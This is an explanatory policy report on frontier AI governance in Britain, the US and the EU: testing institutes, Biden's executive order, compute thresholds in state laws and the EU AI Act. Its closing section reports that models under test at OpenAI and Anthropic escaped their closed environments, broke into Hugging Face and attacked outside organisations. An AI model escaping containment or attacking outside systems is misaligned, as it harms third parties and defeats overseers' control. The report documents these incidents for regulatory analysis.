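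Some powers may come through a different law. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office said in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would consider how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament. A week later the government tabled an amendment to the bill. In a critical article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the amendment as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish refusal. These powers would apply where an essential service, such as an energy company, relied on the model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the more modest purpose of learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with regulations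 and consultation to follow.

Smith objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. Three years of gathering expertise had not guaranteed a careful debate. The hardest choices would come after the vote, as with the American law on reporting cyber incidents. The bill had still not passed at the end of November.

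On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a dedicated AI law. Constantin reports that he thought a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be counter-productive, that no single country could pass such a law alone, and that Britain might lose access to the newest models. Six days earlier his prime minister, Burnham, had called for independent experts to check developers' work. The two positions are compatible only if an international agreement requires the checks or companies consent to them. Burnham hopes to reach such an agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

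### Whether building institutions first is cheaper

Leicht, who preferred such institutes to early rules, wrote that founding one brings "almost none of the costs" of regulation. The British case supports him on the costs he listed. The institute imposed no paperwork, so industry had no reason to organise against it, and both main parties continued to support it. Leicht expected trouble where governments tied an institute to more contentious policy, as the United States had done. Burnham's use of the letter also supports Leicht's view that an institute gains credibility for the next policy window.

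His list omitted one early drawback. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, a House of Lords committee complained in February 2024 that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee wanted more attention to commercial opportunities and near-term risks, and warned that a few large companies might capture the regulators. An institution can entrench one view of a problem without making any rules, because its staff are experts in what its founders worried about. The harm was modest here because other departments still handled bias and competition, but campaigners on those issues could reasonably feel that their subject had lost priority.

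The larger drawback appeared only when ministers considered legislation. The institute depends on companies' goodwill, and according to Constantin, officials feared that a new regulator could end its early access to American models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) had already described the institute in October as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew. Sunak's government had chosen this arrangement because it needed no law, but the arrangement later became a reason not to pass one. This is a milder form of lock-in than a bad statute would create, since Parliament can still legislate by an ordinary vote.

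It is uncertain how much access Britain would lose. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union. The difference is four percentage points, even though the EU has binding rules for these models and Britain has none. However, the figures cover products on sale, and a company could keep selling in Britain while refusing to show the institute its unreleased models. Reynolds's fear is therefore plausible for the institute but weaker for the country as a whole. Byrne answers that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain, because the market is large enough that companies would lose business by leaving.

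*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, made the fullest case against relying on testing alone. It praised the institute's work as invaluable but listed ten gaps in British policy. Companies need not provide a model before release or report an incident, and nobody has the power to halt a deployment. Voluntary cooperation also provides no way to resolve a disagreement when the institute thinks a model is dangerous and its developer does not. The fixes OpenAI made in 2025 do not address such disagreements, where a regulator would matter most.

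Narayan uses history to argue for putting institutions first. He said early British laws on child labour in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that conditions began to improve in 1833, when the government created an inspectorate of four people. The example supports his point that a law needs capable staff. But the Factory Act of 1833 also gave the inspectors the right to enter mills and penalise owners who broke the rules. Without the right of entry, they could have visited only the mills whose owners invited them, which would probably have been the better-run ones.

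Britain's experience does not prove that the institute displaced the law. Ministers had other reasons to delay, including relations with Washington and the copyright dispute, and a country with few frontier developers would hesitate to regulate them anyway. A broad statute would also have been unwise in 2023, because the people who were to carry out the tests were still inventing them. That objection does not apply to a short law on access. Leading companies had just publicly agreed to let governments test their models, and by May 2024 MPs knew that some were not doing so. To make that promise binding, Parliament would have had to decide which models it covered and when companies must hand them over, but not how safe a model had to be.

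## The 2023 US executive order and its compute threshold

On 30 October 2023, two days before governments met at Bletchley Park to discuss voluntary testing, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It legally required companies training the most powerful AI models to tell the government about them and share the results of their safety tests. Officials set a provisional threshold of 10^26 training operations to identify these models. The order lasted just under 15 months, but the threshold remains in state law almost two years after the order ended.

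### From voluntary promises to an order

Officials had some material to work from. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had published voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. That July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test models before release and share information about the dangers. The administration announced at the same time that it was drafting an executive order, which Biden signed about three months later. According to the Associated Press, he had told his chief of staff that "we can't move at a normal government pace".

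Congress was moving more slowly. Schumer's forums began only in September, no broad AI bill was close to passing, and the House of Representatives spent most of October without a Speaker. A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, but can only direct federal agencies and use powers that Congress has already granted. The drafters therefore had to find an existing law that applied to private AI companies.

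The order's drafters chose the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government collect information about the country's industrial capacity. The act let them demand reports but gave them no ready way to license developers or hold developers liable for harm. The result was close to what Casper and colleagues later called process regulation, although the drafters had chosen it partly because they could impose it without Congress. At the signing, Biden said Congress still needed to act.

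### What developers had to report

The reporting duty covered companies that were developing or intended to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping people make biological weapons. A company had to report its training plans, how it protected the model from theft, who held the finished model, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system do harm. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

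The order left it to the Commerce Department to decide which models and clusters were covered. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

These requirements were a small part of a long order. The Congressional Research Service counted more than 100 specific actions assigned to over 50 federal bodies, on subjects including civil rights, workers, immigration and the government's own use of AI.

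The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey of developers in early 2024. In September it proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, and estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed the thresholds. It had not finished the regulation when Biden left office, so the government was still relying on the interim thresholds almost 15 months after the order. The department did not publish the reports it received, so nobody outside the government can tell how useful they were.

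### What survived the revocation

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the reporting duty ended with it. Three days later he told agencies to review all their actions under the order and undo any that hindered American leadership in AI.

Much of the administrative work survived this review. Agencies kept their chief AI officers, and NIST's technical guidance remained available. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on the government's own use of AI, but the new rules still required safeguards for high-impact uses.

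The most important survivor was the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up within NIST to do much of the testing the order called for. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He gave it a more commercial purpose, including defending American companies against burdensome foreign rules, but kept its role in testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. The company fixed them within one business day.

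Like Britain's institute, CAISI is a voluntary body that outlasted a change of government and lost the word "safety" from its name. The reporting duty, which was binding, did not survive. This fits Leicht's view that institutions meet less resistance than rules, but the duty was also easier for a president to remove. Trump could end it with a signature, whereas closing the institute would have meant losing staff and company agreements that his own officials found useful.

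### The cost of working with one party

Green-Lowe, who wanted AI safety groups to do more advocacy, thought some advocates had been careless to push for an order that only one party supported. He argued in 2025 that the order could have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, because a company could report that its model seemed dangerous and release it anyway. He thought stronger laws therefore needed to follow, and that going around Congress made them harder to pass. In his view, advocates should have found some Republicans willing to endorse the policy publicly before it was enacted. One reader went further and blamed the order for lasting Republican opposition to a subject that had been fairly neutral.

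Other readers defended the order. One said it had drawn attention to safety tests inside the companies and had made it politically normal for government to take an interest in how developers train models as well as what they sell. A company that must report bad results also has a reason to avoid them. Another reader thought Republicans were only weakly opposed to whatever Biden had supported, and pointed to a new Republican interest in protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Green-Lowe largely agreed on this point. The Republican staff he had met in 2025 did not object to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to see what position the Trump administration would take.

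Republicans turned against the order itself. In December 2023, five weeks after Biden signed it, Trump promised to cancel it on his first day. The party's 2024 platform called it a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and accused it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". That accusation was presumably aimed at its sections on civil rights and equity rather than at reports on biological weapons tests. Leicht saw a similar problem with the EU's AI Act. A short order on testing alone would have given opponents less to attack, though Trump might have revoked it anyway, since he ended 78 of Biden's executive actions in a single document on his first day in office.

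Republicans were more divided on safety testing and the reporting threshold. In April 2024 two Republican senators, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, joined a Democrat and an independent in proposing federal oversight of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill with the same threshold. It would have required developers to put such models through a government evaluation before release, a much stricter requirement than any in Biden's order.

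The party's leaders were less receptive. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". But that July the administration's AI Action Plan assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that suited it. A year later, after leaving that post, he wrote that some ideas in an AI safety bill drafted by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Trump was still calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax that autumn.

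This record supports the readers who thought Republican opposition was reversible more than the one who called it lasting. Republicans rejected Biden's order as a whole, but several were willing to reuse its main idea, and the administration kept the testing body. The record also supports Green-Lowe's complaint that the order achieved little that was binding. Congress passed no law to replace the reporting duty in 2025, when Republicans controlled both houses. That may be due more to the party's dislike of regulation than to the order's association with Biden, but the two causes are hard to separate.

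It is also hard to say how much the order did to make safety testing normal. Three months before Biden signed it, leading companies had already promised to test their models, and they kept giving models to CAISI after the legal duty ended. The order may have strengthened the practice, but those promises and the Bletchley summit also encouraged it.

Democrats have since made the subject partisan as well. That November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced proposals for tougher state rules and accused Trump of allowing "the fox to guard the henhouse". Republicans could read that as evidence that AI safety is a Democratic cause, regardless of what they remember about the 2023 order.

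### How to count training operations

The order's threshold refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it on text divided into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again. The total is therefore about six operations per parameter per token:

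C ≈ 6 · N · D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 16.7 trillion tokens (1.67 × 10^13) takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13, or about 10^26, operations.

The threshold was well above the compute used to train two models published in 2024. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and only the parameters in use count towards N. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the total is about 3.3 × 10^24, or one thirtieth of the threshold. V3 was competitive with the best American models of the time on many tests.

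Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip of 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a real training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 25,000 chips would take about 116 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $140 million.

Regulators liked this measure because a developer can calculate training compute before starting, whereas it can test a model for dangerous abilities only after at least part of the training. The figure also does not depend on the developer's honesty about risks or a regulator's judgement of them. And a high threshold exempts universities and small companies, which cannot afford training runs that large.

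### Why 10^26

The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. The figure had appeared in July 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, a paper whose 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argues that frontier models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to make a released model reliably safe, and models can spread quickly once somebody copies or publishes them. It proposes safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a way to enforce both, possibly through licences.

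To apply any of this, a government needs a legal definition of a frontier model. In an appendix, the paper gave 10^26 operations as an example of a simple test. It described compute as an imperfect stand-in for dangerous abilities and predicted that regulators would revise the definition as the technology changed.

The threshold of 10^26 operations probably appealed in 2023 because it exceeded the training compute of every known model and was about five times outsiders' estimate for GPT-4. It would cover the next generation of models but impose no duty on products already for sale, which made it easier for companies to accept. But nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations or that they are safe below it.

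In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler supported compute thresholds, but only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination. Tests of each model would then determine what safeguards it needed. Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, was more critical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that fixed thresholds would probably fail. She suggested a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example by covering a set percentage of each year's largest models.

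A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better methods had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate had continued from October 2023, developers in December 2026 could match the performance of a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations using about 4 × 10^24, or one twenty-fifth as many. Given the study's margin of error, the fraction could be anywhere from one sixth to less than one hundredth. The estimate was available in March 2024, before California's legislature had voted on any bill containing the 10^26 threshold.

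### A provisional number in permanent laws

Other governments soon adopted compute thresholds, with different rules for changing them.

| Measure | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Who can change the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | 10^26 | 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission can designate other models | The European Commission |
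| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | A state agency, every year from 2027 |
| California's SB 53 (signed 2025) | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The legislature, with yearly advice |

EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 in December 2023, about six weeks after Biden's order. The lower figure covered GPT-4 and some other models already in use. Unlike the US order, EU law presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, but the developer can try to show that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its abilities, number of users or other criteria. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists the size of the models covered among the main differences between these frameworks.

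In California, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The original bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test would have kept the bill current as training methods improved. Critics objected that it would one day cover cheap models from small companies, so Wiener replaced it with a condition that covered models must have cost more than $100 million to train. As a partial substitute for the test, the amended bill required a state agency to update the definition by regulation every year from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it regulated models based on their size and cost.

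A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law on transparency that uses the same 10^26 threshold. The bill had originally let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments removed that power and excluded every model below the compute threshold. They also gave the Department of Technology the weaker role of sending the legislature recommended changes once a year. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, a year after the law took effect.

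The threshold became harder to change as it moved from an executive order into statute. Under Biden's order, the Commerce Department could have replaced it at any time. Under SB 53, legislators must pass a new bill, which every affected company can lobby against. The change partly reflected a reasonable preference for having elected politicians decide, and a fixed number also gives companies certainty.

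New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 had an extra test, which would have covered a smaller model distilled from (trained to imitate) a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) says that SB 53 also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, and warns that California's early choices about which companies to cover will shape how the state manages risks for years.

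*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, pointed out that as computing became cheaper, more models could cross the threshold, which might bring in more developers than legislators had intended. This was a sensible reading of hardware trends, but it didn't account for improving methods, which let developers build a given model with less compute.

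### Strong models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. A forum post the next day quoted the disclosure as saying that many of the models had used "considerably less", and noted Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes training after the first stage (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

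That clarification matters because SB 53 adds the compute for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. Anthropic's models therefore do not fall below the threshold merely because of what the company chose to count.

SB 53 still applies to Anthropic if the company has trained even one model above the threshold. According to the National Law Review, the law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. Kaplan's word "most" implies that some Claude models used at least 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, guessed in a reply to backslashN that these include Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models.

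Other duties under SB 53 apply to each model separately. A company must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report serious incidents that involve one. SB 53 requires neither for a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable the model is. A developer that has never crossed this threshold has no duties under the law, so it could release a model as capable as most of Anthropic's 2026 models without reporting anything to California.

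Wiener's original test would almost certainly have covered these models, since 2026 frontier models perform far better than anything trained in 2024. The $100 million condition that replaced it would have widened the gap, because models trained with less compute usually cost less too.

The disclosure weakens compute thresholds more for later models than for the largest ones. Nesov estimates that Fable 5 used about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods introduced in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three. Another developer using those methods would then still need about 10^26 operations to match it. A high threshold can therefore catch the first developer to reach a new level of capability, but is much less likely to catch those who reach it a year or two later. *Frontier AI Regulation* had named the spread of dangerous models as one of its three reasons for regulating. backslashN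 saw the disclosure as bad news for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

Kaplan's figures also show a problem with enforcement. When the Department of Technology recommends a new definition, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law) requires it to consider whether outsiders can verify which models are covered. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks several of them used fewer than 10^26. If an informed outsider can be wrong by a factor of three or more, the state cannot rely on public estimates to find a company that has failed to report.

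### Lowering the number or replacing it

The obvious fix is to lower the threshold, and some legislators have already proposed doing so. On 7 December 2026, three days after Kaplan's disclosure, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53. Among other changes, it would lower the threshold to 10^25 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). She and her staff had probably chosen that number before Kaplan published his, since drafting a bill takes more than three days.

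The bill Anthropic drafted for Congress also used a threshold of 10^25 operations. Sacks objected that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and hurt startups. On 30 November he called the figure about 100 times too low, because he put leading models near 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later undercut that comparison, since most of one leading company's models had used less than a tenth of 10^27 operations. Sacks's objection about future coverage is stronger. As chips become cheaper, many more companies will be able to afford 10^25 operations, and a law that imposed heavy duties on all of them would be hard to defend. A revenue condition like the one in SB 53 can spare small companies if the heavier duties depend on it.

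A lower threshold will also go out of date. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, better methods would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold after about 27 months. Green-Lowe had expected something like this. His group's model bill included an office to revise its thresholds and a way to cover AI models whose danger did not match their compute. He thought the whole measure might be obsolete by 2028.

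Developers are considering measures other than compute for their own purposes. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A loss limit would be based on the result of training, so it would cover an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, and Kaplan thought it had drawbacks as a basis for limits.

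In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating developers instead of individual models. The rules could apply, for example, to developers that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. A company could not avoid such rules by training its models more efficiently. But a spending test would miss a small developer that copies a frontier model at low cost, so legislators would still need some test of what a model can do. SB 53 already uses part of this design. Several of its duties apply to the whole company, but the law covers a company only if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations.

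The statute requires the California Department of Technology to recommend definitions that cover developers "who are themselves at the frontier" of AI, in the words of the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The department could therefore advise legislators to lower the compute threshold, add a performance test, or let an agency change the threshold. Any of these would need a new law, because the 2025 amendments removed the power to make such changes by regulation.

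## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models have legal safety duties and can be fined for breaching them. EU negotiators agreed on these duties less than six weeks after Biden signed his order. They could move so quickly because they added the duties to a bill that had been under negotiation since 2021, although it was not originally drafted with such models in mind.

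### From uses to models

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. To become law, the proposal needed the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, to agree on a text. The Commission treated AI as a product and classified it by its intended use. According to the Commission's overview, *AI Act*, the law bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit. It treats most other AI systems as posing little or no risk.

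A general-purpose model has no single intended use. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, but the proposal would not have applied to that model until another company built it into a product such as a recruitment tool. That company would then have had to meet the requirements, although only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model.

The Future of Life Institute asked the EU to close this gap in August 2021. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency, at first moved the other way. That November it proposed an article saying that general-purpose systems did not fall under the Act merely because someone might put them to a regulated use. France, the next president, proposed the first real duties for these systems in May 2022. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position would have applied high-risk requirements to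 general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk purposes, but it left the Commission to work out how. Officials had therefore spent a year on the subject before the public noticed it, and they still had not settled how to regulate these systems.

The European Parliament's text, which passed on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, put duties on the developer of any "foundation model", regardless of how customers used it. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights and democracy, meet standards for data and cybersecurity, and register their models. Developers of models that generated text or images would also have had to summarise the copyrighted material used in training. The text did not distinguish between models by size, so a start-up would have had the same basic duties for a small model as OpenAI would have had for GPT-4.

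### Four weeks at the end of 2023

By late October the negotiators broadly agreed on two tiers, with light duties for all models and heavier ones for the most powerful. The talks broke down on 10 November because France, Germany and Italy now opposed any binding rules for models. The three governments then circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. They argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI, as the Commission had originally intended. They also had companies to protect, including Mistral, a French developer founded that spring, and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Both companies lobbied against the model rules, and one of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022.

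Parliament refused to drop the rules, and both sides were short of time. Lawyers and translators needed months to prepare the text for a final vote before the June 2024 European elections. Supporters of the bill could cite a real legislative deadline, which many policy-window arguments lack.

The final talks began on 6 December. Negotiators settled most of the model rules in a first session of about 22 hours, spent much of the remaining time on police use of facial recognition, and announced a deal shortly before midnight on 8 December.

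The final rules kept two tiers of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release their models openly are exempt from some of these duties, as Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations, must also test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A new AI Office inside the Commission supervises compliance, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

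The Act leaves much of its substance undefined. It describes a general-purpose model as one with "significant generality" but does not say how general that is. Nor does it explain when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it, which tests are good enough, or how far a developer must reduce a risk. The negotiators left these questions to Commission guidance and to a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025, that companies could follow to show compliance. France, Germany and Italy had wanted a code instead of a law, but this code was backed by the Act.

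France held out until 2 February 2024, when the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously. Later that month Mistral, which had presented itself as Europe's independent alternative to the American companies, announced a partnership with Microsoft, angering some members of Parliament. The Act took effect in stages from 1 August 2024.

### The code of practice

The AI Office asked 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, and the experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025.

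The experts drafting the code faced objections from opposite directions. Developers complained that the drafts went beyond the Act, especially on external testing. When the third draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights, legislators who had negotiated the Act protested that the experts were rewriting the law. Authors and publishers thought the copyright chapter was too weak. In April 2025 the Trump administration wrote to the Commission to oppose the whole code.

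The experts delivered the final version on 10 July, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties began. Eight days later, the Commission published its guidelines on who was covered. These set 10^23 operations as a rough threshold for calling a model general-purpose, and made a company that modified a model responsible for the modified version if the changes used more than a third of the original training compute. Developers thus had 15 days between learning how the Commission interpreted the law and having to comply with it. However, the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the supervisors' approach in the intervening year as very cooperative (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

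On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in the Act, including its rules for general-purpose models. The Commission refused. Mistral signed the code anyway, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and about 20 others by the start of August. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went beyond the Act, and no leading Chinese developer signed. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

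Some terms still needed work. The code expects developers to have independent outsiders evaluate most new models with systemic risk, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about what should count as qualified and independent. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the whole Act as a space for perpetual experiment and argues that this makes it less stable. This design matches Collingridge's advice, which has the same drawback.

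### What the EU postponed in 2026

On 19 November 2025, a day after France and Germany called for a delay to the high-risk rules, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), legislators separated it from a wider package on data and privacy and fast-tracked it because the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July.

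| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
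| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

By early December 2026, the amendments were law and the grace period for marking content had just ended, but the wider package was still under negotiation. The law firm Steptoe (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not suspend or defer model developers' duties. The Omnibus also extended the AI Office's powers to cover supervision of certain AI systems that developers build on their own models.

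Critics of "the AI Act" are therefore often talking about the part the Commission wrote in 2021. Businesses wanted the high-risk rules postponed mainly because the technical standards and guidance they needed were unfinished. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) reports that many providers still struggle to tell AI from traditional software, and that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems add little to the Act. That difficulty may affect a company selling statistical software, but not a chatbot developer. Complaints about the model rules concern copyright, outside testing, the lateness of the code and, since the summer of 2026, whether the rules apply to models still in testing.

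This complicates Leicht's verdict that the Act had used up much political goodwill and was very unpopular in the member states that matter most to AI. Leicht also thought the Act had left the French government determined to obstruct safety efforts, and that the AI Office was being criticized for it. The model rules did depend on a bill that carried many other groups' demands, and they nearly failed with it. But when governments reduced the Act's burdens, they postponed the high-risk rules and gave the AI Office more to do. The resentment Leicht described was real, but in practice it mostly affected the safety advocates' allies.

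### Whether the duties could have waited

The best evidence that the model rules could not have been adopted later is what happened to the AI Liability Directive. The Commission proposed this related bill in September 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. It was still in negotiation when Parliament's term ended. In February 2025 the new Commission, which had made competitiveness its priority, announced that it would withdraw the bill because it saw no prospect of agreement. If the model rules had been left unfinished in 2023, they would have gone to the same Commission, and the Trump administration would have lobbied against them.

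The Omnibus, however, shows that legislators can add rules later when a bill is already under negotiation and the harm is easy to see. They used it to ban AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, which the Commission had not proposed, and the package took only eight months from proposal to law. Duties to assess the risk of losing control of an AI system would have met more resistance, at least until the summer of 2026. If the Commission had waited until then to begin a new law, and the process had taken as long as it did for the AI Act, the duties would have applied in late 2030.

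The EU spent months trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its binding powers began in August. Anthropic agreed in June, according to The Next Web. The prospect of these powers probably helped, although Britain's institute, which has no such powers, had been testing some companies' models before release since 2024. The Next Web article also quotes a lawyer's warning that refusing information or blocking an evaluation is an offence in itself. It adds that President Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google under a different law in July, so the Commission's use of its powers may also provoke trade retaliation.

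Enforcement still relies heavily on what companies disclose. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, campaign groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Building that capacity takes expert staff more than new legislation, so in this respect Britain's choice to start by building an institute looks wise.

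### Models that escape during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had attacked three outside organisations during tests. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers on 24 August, and in October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents. According to Uuk's newsletter, it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

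On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

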